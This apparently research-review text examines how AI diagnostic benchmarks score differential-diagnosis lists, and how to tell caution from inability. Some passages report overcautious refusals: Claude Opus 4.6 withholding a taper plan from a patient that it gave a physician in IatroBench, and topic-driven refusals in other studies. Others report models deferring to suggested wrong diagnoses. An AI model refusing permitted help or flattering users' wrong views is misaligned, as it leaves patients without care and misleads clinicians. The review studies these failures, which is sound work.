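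One of their examples shows which answers the formula scores highly. A 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis has bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. The reference differential also includes bronchitis, lung cancer, tuberculosis and acute fluid on the lungs, and expands to 13 entries. The table compares GPT-4o with MediPhi, a small medical model. The last row of the table gives the scores recalculated with bronchiectasis as the only reference diagnosis.

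| | GPT-4o | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses listed | Bronchiectasis, bleeding in the lungs, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, pulmonary embolism, pneumonia | Pneumonia, bronchitis, tuberculosis, pulmonary embolism, lung cancer |
| Includes the patient's disease | Yes | No |
| Entries after expansion | 16 | 15 |
| Entries shared with the reference | 3 | 8 |
| Published score | 2 × 3 ÷ (16 + 13) = 0.21 | 2 × 8 ÷ (15 + 13) = 0.57 |
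| Score against bronchiectasis alone | 2 × 3 ÷ (16 + 3) = 0.32 | 2 × 2 ÷ (15 + 3) = 0.22 |

MediPhi's list omits the patient's disease but scores almost three times as high as GPT-4o's, which includes it. MediPhi's eight shared entries come from bronchitis (three), lung cancer (three) and tuberculosis (two). Lim and colleagues defend the result by arguing that MediPhi's list is more coherent for a patient prone to lung infections, and it does match three of the five reference conditions, against one for GPT-4o. But cystic fibrosis is also a well-known cause of bronchiectasis, so the omission is hard to excuse. MediPhi's high score mostly reflects agreement about diseases the patient does not have, and GPT-4o scores higher when only her actual disease counts.

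In a test of 22 models on 730 synthetic patients, MediPhi rose from 20th place on ordinary accuracy to second on the new tree score. Its five diagnoses included the correct one in 66.6% of cases, compared with 83.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, which came first on both measures. Lim and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy undervalues specialised medical models. But only 0.034 separates second place from 20th on the tree score (0.353 and 0.319), and the results table gives no margins of error. MedGemma-27B, the other medical model, rose by just one place.

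The models scored about 60% when only the ICD-10 chapter had to match, and between 10% and 20% at the most specific level. The researchers take this as a sign that models often understand the general clinical picture. But chapter matches were easy to get here, since 46% of the reference diagnoses belonged to two chapters, respiratory and circulatory diseases.

The coding also introduces errors. The software that turned written diagnoses into codes agreed with clinicians on 93.1% of 101 test terms. It coded "transient fatigue" as heat fatigue, which is in the chapter on injuries, although Lim and colleagues describe all the errors as near misses within the same parent category. One of their example cases gives lupus the code M34, which belongs to systemic sclerosis, a different autoimmune disease. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh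 (2026) tried to sort models' errors by chapter and found that some very rare diseases have no ICD-10 code.

### Where distance in the tree fails to measure harm

ICD-10 groups diseases mostly by organ or cause, and neither determines how dangerous it is to mistake one disease for another. The table applies the same formula to three pairs of single diagnoses.

| Reference diagnosis | Model's answer | Tree score | What the difference means for the patient |
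|---|---|---|---|
| Rib fracture, code S22.9 | Rib fracture, code S22.3 | 0.75 | Little or nothing |
| Stroke from a blocked artery (I63) | Stroke from bleeding in the brain (I61) | 0.67 | Clot-dissolving drugs may help in the first and kill in the second |
| Bleeding around the brain (I60) | Bacterial meningitis (G00) | 0 | Either can call for an urgent brain scan and a lumbar puncture |

A correct answer with a slightly different code scores only a little higher than a potentially fatal misdiagnosis. The third answer scores zero, although it could lead a doctor to the tests that reveal the bleed. Reweighting the levels would not fix this, because the tree contains no information about treatment or urgency.

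Wu and colleagues instead grade answers by how they would affect the patient's care. Their judge gives 4 or 5 points for naming the main cause of the chest pain, because they reason that care would then stay largely the same. A wrong diagnosis that calls for similar emergency care gets 2 points. A wrong diagnosis that would change the care gets 1, and so does a list that omits a time-critical disease in the reference. This scale is much closer to what a hospital needs to know, but it depends on the judge's medical knowledge, so the disagreements between judges matter here too.

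### All-or-nothing scoring in the PrIME-LLM study

A scoring rule can also be too strict about the list as a whole. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models saw each case in stages and answered questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students compared the written answers with the manual's multiple-choice options. An answer earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

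HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) puts the failure rate, the share of questions without full credit, above 80% for every model in differential diagnosis and below 40% in final diagnosis. With partial credit, the same models were about 75% accurate in differential diagnosis and about 85% to 95% accurate in final diagnosis and treatment, according to the health newsletter Peter Attia MD.

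Both sets of figures can be true. If a model has a 75% chance of judging each of a question's six options correctly, independently of the others, it will get all six right only 0.75⁶ = 18% of the time and fail the other 82%.

*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the university hospital group Mass General Brigham, reports that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The main text of the original paper gives no 90% figure for final diagnosis, only an overall accuracy of 81% to 90% across all question types. The 90% figure probably includes partial credit, while the 80% figure allows none. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the change in scoring rule, although differential diagnosis was also the weakest area under partial credit.

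The phrase "failed to produce an appropriate differential" is also too strong. A list counts as a failure if it has every correct condition plus one that the answer key excludes, just as it does if it leaves out the most dangerous disease. The failure rate alone cannot support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that models settle on a single answer too early, because a model that listed too many possibilities would also fail.

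The study's headline measure, the PrIME-LLM score, needs similar care. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and divides the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. If the accuracies in order around the chart are a₁ to a₅, the score is:

(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model with 85% accuracy in every area would score 0.72, because each term in the score multiplies two accuracies. The published scores ran from 0.64 to 0.78, while accuracy ran from 81% to 90%, and most of that gap comes from the multiplication. The score and accuracy ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

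Rao and colleagues disabled web search and left optional reasoning modes off, so the results are a baseline, not the best the models could do. Models built for step-by-step reasoning still did better, with an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76 against 0.67 for the rest. The newest models in the study included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

### What a looser rule can recover

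A looser rule is right to credit an answer that exact match rejects when the model has identified the patient's disease. Examples include "blood clot in the lung", "rib fracture" and a more detailed code for the same illness. In MedSafe-Dx, counting such answers raised the score from 17.2% to 52.4%, a difference too large to ignore when interpreting a low score.

But the same table shows that even after the correction, GPT-5.2's first diagnosis was wrong in 47.6% of cases, and 31.6% of its lists had no accepted match among the first three entries. Wording also probably doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's lower inclusion rate, since human graders, not a code-matching program, decided which answers were correct.

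Counting every mention of the right disease as a correct answer would be too lenient. Singh and colleagues tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on 2,000 rare-disease cases. The correct disease appeared in 25.3% of its responses, but the model gave it as its diagnosis in only 15.5%. Allowing for answers in the wrong format raised that to 16.3%. In the other 9% of cases, the model mentioned the disease without choosing it, so a doctor who read only the final answer would not have seen it.

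The list of pneumonia, heart attack and pericarditis for the knee-replacement patient is wrong whichever synonyms or codes are used. Such a list may still prompt a useful test, but that would have to be measured separately.

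## How can caution be told from inability?

The list for the knee-replacement patient gives three possible diagnoses, pneumonia, heart attack and pericarditis, and all three are wrong. It is not an abstention, because it includes no statement that the findings leave the cause open or that the cause may be something else.

A cautious model would do at least one thing that a mistaken model does not. It might decline to name a diagnosis, state low confidence in the ones it names, leave some probability for causes it hasn't listed, or ask for the test that would separate the candidates, which here is the CT scan. But a model can also abstain at random or recommend a scan for everybody. These behaviours are evidence of caution only if they are more common in the cases the model would otherwise get wrong. (Covering the must-not-miss diagnoses can also make a list safer, but that depends on which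 conditions the model names, not on how sure it is.)

### Does the model abstain on its errors?

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model would diagnose six of ten patients correctly. If it answers all ten cases, its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 40%. If it abstains on exactly the four it would get wrong, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate to zero. If it abstains on four at random, coverage is again 60%, but the error rate stays at about 40%. The model that answers every case and the one that abstains perfectly both score six out of ten on exact match, although the first makes four wrong diagnoses and the second makes none.

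Abstaining on low-confidence cases can't improve the accuracy of a model that never gets the answer right. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, includes a counting task in which the baseline model assigned zero probability to the correct count in each of 126 decisions. Its error rate was 100% even among its most confident answers.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 cases, mostly from medical exams, and asked for one diagnosis per case. In another run, they let the models abstain if the information was insufficient. The table shows three of the models, with shares of wrong answers calculated from the published figures.

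| Model | Right, abstention not offered | Right, abstention offered | Abstained | Wrong, abstention not offered | Wrong, abstention offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 64.7% | 61.4% | 11.9% | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 72.9% | 5.3% | 24.1% | 21.8% |
| Med42-8B | 50.5% | 46.2% | 4.0% | 49.5% | 49.8% |

All three models lost between 3 and 4.3 points of accuracy, but they differed in how many wrong answers they avoided. Per 100 cases, MedGemma-27B gave up about 3 right answers and avoided almost 9 wrong ones, so its lower score reflects caution. GPT-5-mini gave up 3 right answers to avoid about 2 wrong ones. That is still better than abstaining at random, which would have lost it three right answers for every wrong one avoided. Med42-8B gave up more than 4 right answers and avoided no wrong ones.

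Part of each change may be chance, because the models wrote new answers in each run. The grading was also imperfect, because two physicians confirmed only 69% of a sample of the matches that the automated judge had accepted. Fang and colleagues recommend recording abstentions separately from wrong diagnoses. Otherwise, these three models would look much alike.

Refusals have lowered diagnosis scores before. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* (Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2024) tested the three models on 324 radiology quiz cases, presented as text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined six, on the grounds that offering a differential diagnosis would be "irresponsible and potentially harmful", and the researchers marked all six as errors. Its three suggestions per case included the right diagnosis in 132 cases, compared with 160 for GPT-4o. Six more correct answers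 would still have left it 22 cases behind.

Refusals can have a much larger effect on newer models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusal rates of 8.0% to 99.4% on five of eight benchmarks. On one of the five, which covers rare diseases, the model refused nearly all the inherited metabolic diseases but answered far more of the autoimmune diseases that begin in adulthood. On two others, refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. Because the refusals follow the topic so closely, they look more like a content restriction than a response to inconclusive findings, although the study could not establish what triggers them. A low score on such a benchmark is therefore not good evidence of either poor diagnostic skill or clinical caution.

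The number of abstentions is weak evidence of caution on its own. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) argues that models grading medical answers should aim to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, not just abstain more often. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the very small model Qwen3-0.6B abstained on 41% of ordinary medical questions and 39% of altered versions that lacked information. The larger Qwen3-14B abstained less often, but its rate rose from 22% to 28% when information was missing. When the prompt included worked examples, the smaller model's rate also rose, from 16% to 29%.

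### What do the stated probabilities show?

A model that gives an answer can still indicate uncertainty through its probabilities. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for the true diagnosis, 0 for the others). The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true diagnosis. Lower is better for both. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains that the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster can expect the best score only by stating the true probabilities. The log score is also strictly proper.

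The table compares two invented forecasts for the knee-replacement patient. Both list the same three diagnoses in the same order, but one assigns a 30% probability to other causes.

| | Nothing left for other causes | 30% left for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 50% | 35% |
| Heart attack | 30% | 21% |
| Pericarditis | 20% | 14% |
| Any other cause | 0% | 30% |
| Brier score, true diagnosis pulmonary embolism | 1.38 | 0.68 |
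| Log score, true diagnosis pulmonary embolism | Infinite | 1.20 |
| Brier score, if it had been pneumonia | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Log score, if it had been pneumonia | 0.69 | 1.05 |

When the true cause is not among the three listed diagnoses, exact match gives zero to both the forecast that left 30% for other causes and the one that left 0%. The Brier and log scores favour the first forecast in that case, but penalise it when the true cause is on the list. Under the Brier score, leaving 30% improves the expected score if more than 15% of such patients have an unlisted cause, assuming the three listed diagnoses are in the right proportions to each other. In Kanjee and colleagues' difficult cases, GPT-4's lists lacked the correct diagnosis 36% of the time, so a forecast of 0% for other causes would have been hard to defend.

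Good calibration doesn't prove skill, however. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested how well models chose the next action for a patient. A forecast that gave every patient the same probabilities, based on how common each action was in earlier data, had a calibration error of 0.009, close to perfect. A model could likewise assign 30% to other causes in every case and be right on average without recognising any of the doubtful cases. The Brier score is a better test of skill because it also rewards forecasts that differ between patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a Brier score of 0.793, slightly worse than the 0.750 scored by giving every action an equal probability, though the difference could be due to chance.

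Averages can also hide overconfidence in the cases where caution matters most. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right in every trial for most types of case but stated only 75% to 85% confidence, so it looked underconfident. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials and its confidence averaged 73%. Its confidence was 76% when it was right and 70% when it was wrong, a difference too small to warn a doctor. Nine trials is a very small sample, but the result shows why researchers should check calibration separately in ambiguous cases.

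Chiu and colleagues also plotted each model's confidence against its accuracy to separate "overconfidently wrong" answers from "appropriately uncertain" ones. They used the stated confidences without rescaling them to add up to one. However, their accuracy measure includes approximate matches, so a confident near miss can look better than it should.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to label its diagnoses as low, medium or high confidence. With the simpler method, accuracy hardly varied between the labels, and 17.4% of all answers were wrong but labelled high confidence. The other method cut that share to 3.1%, and 82.2% of its high-confidence answers were right. The test used only 50 cases, each run five times.

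### Lists whose length depends on uncertainty

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list that gets longer when the model is less certain. To build one that should contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known, and for each one calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.
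2. Sort these 99 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.92.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.92, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%.

If the model gives pneumonia 94%, the list has one entry. If it gives pneumonia 40%, heart attack 22%, pulmonary embolism 15%, pericarditis 12% and every other diagnosis less than 8%, the list has four entries. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a stricter target makes the lists longer.

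The 90% guarantee assumes that new patients resemble the past ones. It is also an average, so the lists could include the correct diagnosis far less often for patients with rare diseases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that an unlucky choice of past patients can make the lists miss the correct diagnosis too often. With 99 past patients, the lists will usually include the correct diagnosis for between 85% and 95% of new patients.

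*Mind the Gap* (2025) applied the method to multiple-choice medical questions. On diagnosis questions, the sets for Llama 3.1 70B averaged 1.1 options and contained the right answer 85% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 95% with 1.2 options, and the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90% with 1.4. The sets can be this short partly because the right answer is always among each question's options.

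In open-ended diagnosis, a lower exact-match score may not be a sign of caution. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that a set built from a model's answers can't include a diagnosis the model never produced. If the correct diagnosis is missing from all of a model's answers in 30% of cases, no threshold can make the set include it in more than 70% of cases. For example, if a patient has pulmonary embolism and the model never produced that diagnosis, a longer list would only add more wrong ones.

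### Doesn't a ranked list already signal uncertainty?

A defender of the three wrong diagnoses might reply that a ranked list is tentative by nature. On this view, a model confident in pneumonia would have listed only pneumonia, so the other two entries show that it was uncertain.

The list does express doubt about which of its entries is right, but not about whether any of them is. The order "pneumonia, heart attack, pericarditis" fits probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and it also fits 12%, 10% and 8% with 70% left for everything else. A doctor would want to act very differently in those two situations. (Whether doctors actually treat such lists as tentative is a separate question.)

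The length of a model's list doesn't help tell caution from inability either if the prompt sets it. A model that must give five diagnoses will give five whether the case is textbook or baffling. *OmniMed-Jev* contrasts a shortlist whose length is part of the model's output with a ranked list that leaves the clinician to decide the cutoff. A diagnosis can also be listed without having much support. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* notes that even an entry near the top may fit the case only weakly.

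The objection is stronger when the model chooses the length of its list, as DeepSeek-R1 did. The length would be a usable sign of doubt if the lists were longer in cases where the model's first answer was wrong, but an average of 11.9 entries can't show whether they were.

### Do models hold back when evidence is missing?

If models were cautious by default, they would abstain when every available answer was wrong, but most don't. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five leading models on medical exam questions with the correct option removed. The models still chose a wrong option in 55% to 81% of the questions from one exam collection and 53% to 82% from another. Prompts that stressed safety made this less common but didn't eliminate it. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues,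 2026) added an explicit option to abstain, and models rarely used it, even when they couldn't see the question.

Exam questions may train models to expect a right answer among the options, so hospital notes are a fairer test. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), Presacan, Grama and colleagues had psychiatrists judge whether each of 1,048 notes from a Romanian hospital contained enough information for a diagnosis. Most of the nine models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient, despite being prompted to abstain in such cases. Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. In general, models that made fewer errors of one kind made more of the other, which suggests that they differed more in how readily they answered than in how well they recognised missing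 evidence. The psychiatrists agreed that information was insufficient in only 9% of the notes, so the rates for those patients are rough.

Asking for more information can be just as indiscriminate. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence for 50 synthetic patients. At each stage, the model could diagnose, ask for another finding or hand the patient to a clinician. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in 80% of cases at the first stage. When it had all of the evidence, it still asked in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

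Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen's requests were useful. Qwen diagnosed correctly 44% of the time after they revealed the finding it had asked for and 38% of the time after they revealed a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. A request for a test is better evidence of caution if the result helps more than a random finding would.

Some models may be able to identify missing information but not ask for it by default. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework meant to make models more open about uncertainty. With BODHI, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question 97% of the time, up from under 8%. Researchers have so far tested the framework only on written cases.

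### Tests that separate the explanations

A low score can't show why a diagnosis is missing, but researchers can change the task and see whether it appears.

One test is to let a model refuse questions, then make it answer the ones it refused. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses this two-pass method on general knowledge questions. In diagnosis, mostly correct forced answers would show that the model had withheld diagnoses it could make. Its refusals would have tracked real uncertainty if the forced answers were wrong more often than its other answers, and would look arbitrary if they were wrong equally often.

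The prompt should not name the missing disease. If a researcher asked "Could this be pulmonary embolism?", a model might answer yes even if it couldn't have produced that diagnosis itself, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Fang and colleagues found that the models averaged 76.9% accuracy when they could choose from a list of options and 57.0% when they couldn't.

If a model is given the same case several times and lists pulmonary embolism in only some of the runs, its absence from any one list was partly chance. If it never appears, the model may be unable to make the diagnosis or may withhold it every time, and repetition can't separate those two. It also takes many runs to be sure that a diagnosis never appears. One that a model gives 20% of the time will be missing from ten runs in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

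The researcher could add the decisive finding by telling the model that the woman's calf is swollen and an ultrasound shows a clot in her leg. If the model was cautious because the evidence was weak, it should now rank pulmonary embolism first and stop abstaining. If it still ranks pneumonia first, the problem is how it uses evidence. GPT-5 similarly kept its old diagnosis in about half of the altered MedEinst cases. A correct answer is less informative, because the new finding may have made the case easy.

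One test is to vary who is asking. If the medical facts are the same and only one kind of user gets the answer, the model doesn't lack the knowledge. But the prompts must not suggest an answer, because models may defer to it. Fang and colleagues told models that either experienced clinicians or untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. All seven models were less accurate after the clinicians' advice. MedGemma-27B replaced 320 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and only 77 with abstentions, and 97% of the new wrong diagnoses were the one the clinicians had suggested. In most cases, the models were deferring to the clinicians rather than becoming more cautious.

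### IatroBench: the same question from a patient and a physician

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used this last approach to separate withholding from lack of knowledge. Gringras wrote 60 medical scenarios and ran each one ten times on six models, producing 3,600 responses. Twenty-two of the scenarios presented the same clinical problem both as a patient's question and as a physician's.

A patient takes 6 mg of the sedative alprazolam a day and has ten days' supply left. Her psychiatrist has retired, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 gave in all ten runs a detailed plan for reducing the dose when a psychiatrist asked about this patient, but refused to provide one in all ten runs when the patient asked.

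The study scored omission harm from 0 (the user has a workable plan) to 4 (total refusal). It also checked whether responses included specific actions a physician had listed in advance. The table covers only the listed actions likely to conflict with safety training, such as providing a dose schedule, and gives the share that responses included, with half credit for partial answers.

| Model | Omission harm, patient asks | Omission harm, physician asks | Actions included, patient asks | Actions included, physician asks |
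|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 73.8% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 72.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.15 | 0.85 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.78 | 79.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.53 | 2.15 | 35.4% | 54.8% |

Across the five models, physicians got 13 percentage points more of the actions that conflicted with safety training than patients did. For other actions, the difference was under 2 points. Gringras concludes that Opus withheld knowledge it had, while Llama 4 did badly with both physicians and patients because it lacked the knowledge.

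For the sixth model, GPT-5.2, a filter removed a third of the answers to physicians and none of the answers to patients, apparently because the answers to physicians contained more drug names and doses. This filtering, rather than caution or ignorance, made the model's omission score higher for physicians (1.61) than for patients (1.09).

The labels oversimplify the difference between Opus and Llama 4. Llama 4 had the largest gap of any model on actions that conflict with safety training, at 19 points, so it seems to have withheld some knowledge as well as lacking much of it. Opus also gave physicians 12 points more of the actions that did not conflict with safety training, so part of its gap may be because physicians' questions get fuller answers in general. In a follow-up on five of the scenarios, most models gave full answers to a lawyer, and to a layperson who mentioned a background in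 pharmacology, which counts against the idea that models give fuller answers only to people with medical credentials.

Automated grading could easily have missed the withholding. Gemini 3 Flash, a standard judge, gave 81.5% of the responses in which the more detailed evaluation found harm an omission score of 0. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) concludes that a refusal doesn't deserve trust just because it sounds cautious.

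The study has several limits. Gringras chose scenarios in which safety training and good care were likely to conflict, so the rates can't be used to estimate what happens in ordinary use. Opus scored all the responses, including its own. However, three other judges also found the gap between responses to patients and responses to physicians, and Opus agreed with two physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The two versions of each question differed in tone and purpose as well as in who was asking. The results date from February 2026.

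The scenarios also mostly concern treatment and advice, so they don't show that models deliberately leave diagnoses off a list. Such withholding is unlikely to explain a low exact-match score when the prompt comes from a physician, as in Sonoda and colleagues' radiology test, because most of these models gave fuller answers to physicians than to other users.

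## When could a list with fewer exact matches be the safer one?

A model can be safer than a higher-scoring one even if it never abstains. Exact match penalises a missed cold and a missed heart attack equally, so ranking diagnoses partly by danger lowers the score but may prevent a death.

Suppose that of 100 patients like the woman with the new knee, 40 have pneumonia, 22 a heart attack, 15 a pulmonary embolism, 12 pericarditis and 11 something else. A model that always puts pneumonia first has a top-1 score of 40%, and one that always puts pulmonary embolism first scores 15%. But if doctors investigate only the first entry, they miss all 15 embolisms with the higher-scoring model. With the lower-scoring model they find all 15, but also order 85 scans that show no clot. The heart attacks go undetected with either model. An untreated embolism can kill, so a doctor could reasonably prefer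 the model that scores 15%.

### Expected harm

That preference depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless work-up, which means tests for a serious disease the patient doesn't have. As a formula:

expected harm = (cost of a serious miss × serious misses) + (cost of a needless work-up × needless work-ups)

The table applies it to three invented models that diagnose the same 100 patients. A needless work-up counts as 1 unit of harm, and the harm from a miss differs across the last three columns.

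| Model | Exact matches | Serious misses | Needless work-ups | Harm if a miss costs 5 | Harm if a miss costs 10 | Harm if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 6 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 130 |
| B | 50 | 3 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 100 |
| C | 50 | 12 | 10 | 70 | 130 | 250 |

If a miss does r times as much harm as a needless work-up, A's harm is 6r + 10 and B's is 3r + 40, so B is safer than A only if r is more than 10. C is never safer than A, because it has twice as many misses and just as many needless work-ups. B and C have the same exact-match score, so a hospital that knew only the scores of 70, 50 and 50 could not tell which of them might be safer than A.

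Few doctors could state their value of r, but their decisions imply one. *The threshold model revisited* explains a classic rule by Pauker and Kassirer for finding the probability of disease at which acting and not acting are equally good. If the probability is p, the average harm is p × r from skipping the work-up and (1 − p) × 1 from doing it. The two are equal when p = 1 ÷ (1 + r). *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. A 20% threshold means r = 4, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

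A ratio of ten corresponds to a threshold of 1/11, so a disease is investigated once its probability reaches about 9%. B is therefore safer for a hospital that would investigate at 5% (a ratio of 19), and A is safer for one that would wait until 20% (a ratio of 4). The example gives the same 9%, because B sends 33 more patients for a work-up than A does and 3 of those 33 have a serious disease.

The threshold should also differ between diseases. The conformal lists described earlier apply one cut-off, such as 8%, to every diagnosis, but a missed pulmonary embolism does more harm than a missed cold, so it should be listed at a lower probability. Misses of the same disease can also differ in harm. *MTDiag* separates direct harm, where the recommended treatment is dangerous in the disease the patient has, from delay, where a model names a mild condition in an emergency. Its example of delay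 is a missed case of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. The formula treats both kinds of miss the same unless its user weights them differently.

### Do models weigh the two errors?

If B's lower score came from a sensible trade-off, the model should change its answers when the relative harm of each kind of error changes. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested this by having four models label 768 patients from a public diabetes dataset as high or low risk. The prompt stated, in one of three phrasings, that missing a future case of diabetes was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse.

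A model should lean towards "high" as misses become more harmful, and towards "low" as false alarms do. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed both this check and a second one, which required the answers to follow the order of the intermediate ratios. More often, a larger number shifted the answer the same way whichever error it applied to. The models' internal activations contained both the patient's risk and which error was worse, but the models failed to combine them properly. The models were 2024 versions of Qwen and Llama, so newer ones may do better, and the test used a two-way label rather than a list. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a low score has traded accuracy for safety.

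### Emergency records

The best real example of the argument for B comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*. They collected 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission to a Boston hospital and asked models to list the patient's diagnoses from what was on record at that moment. They also fine-tuned versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the hospital's own cases. These versions matched the recorded set of diagnoses exactly in 32% to 36% of cases, while no model without this training reached 4%.

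The ranking changed when the researchers looked only at six time-critical conditions: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding in the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke, and bleeding in the gut. The table scales the published rates to 200 patients, 14 of whom have one of these conditions on record.

| | Share of critical conditions caught | Missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 54% | 6.4 | 2 |
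| Clinician reading the same records | 78% | 3.1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 2.1 | 34 |

Under the expected-harm formula, Claude Opus 4.8 is safer than the fine-tuned model if a miss does more than about 7 times as much harm as a false alert. It is safer than the clinician only if a miss does more than about 21 times as much. At any ratio between those two, the clinician is safest, Claude is second, and the fine-tuned model is last, even though it has by far the most exact matches.

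This comparison is a weaker defence of low scores than it seems. One extra diagnosis stops a list from matching exactly, and Claude lost most of its matches that way. It listed nearly six diagnoses per patient, while the record had about 1.4. Claude's lists included 83% of the diagnoses that the early evidence supported, compared with 54% for the fine-tuned model's lists. The comparison shows that a score that penalises extra entries can favour the more dangerous model, but it doesn't justify leaving out the correct diagnosis.

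Some of the false alerts were probably also clinically reasonable. The reference diagnoses come from billing records, which don't show a pulmonary embolism that a doctor rightly suspected and then ruled out. When Li, Guo and colleagues counted only critical diagnoses that the evidence at admission already supported, their fine-tuned model caught 85%, the highest share in the comparison. Its misses were concentrated in patients whose diagnosis was still unconfirmed, for whom a warning is most useful. The comparison with the clinician is rough because the clinician and two of the models were tested on smaller samples than the rest.

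In their chest-pain test, Wu and colleagues also recorded the emergencies each model missed and the cost of the tests it ordered. Three of the ten models resemble A, B and C.

| Model | Average score, 1 to 5 | Median cost of tests | Time-critical diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 24.5% |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | $326 | 45.3% |

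Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored slightly lower than Qwen3.8-27B but missed fewer of the 139 emergencies (34 compared with 42). It also spent about $240 more per patient on average, or roughly $12,000 for each miss avoided across the 400 patients in the test. That figure would be about double in the full collection, where only about 16% of cases were emergencies, compared with 35% in the test. The difference of eight misses could also be due to chance. Lingshu-32B is a much clearer case of model C, because it scored lower, missed more emergencies and spent more than Qwen3.8-27B.

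### Do the lists contain the dangerous conditions?

Emergency records are weighted towards conditions that doctors went on to confirm. A more direct check of a list's safety is to decide in advance which dangerous conditions it should contain and count how many it includes.

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. Three large models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) used the facts extracted from each question to propose three sets of diagnoses: plausible, highly likely and must-not-miss. A diagnosis entered a set if at least two models put it there. A must-not-miss diagnosis had to fit the evidence and be serious enough that a clinician would consider ruling it out, so most questions had three at most.

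The researchers then tested five smaller models on the patients' own words and on a version rewritten as a short clinical summary, without the worry, chat and irrelevant detail. Coverage is the average share of the must-not-miss set that appeared in the answer.

| | Coverage, patient's words | Entries listed | Coverage, rewritten | Entries listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.3% | 7.48 | 25.3% | 3.42 |
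| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 4.62 | 28.5% | 3.58 |
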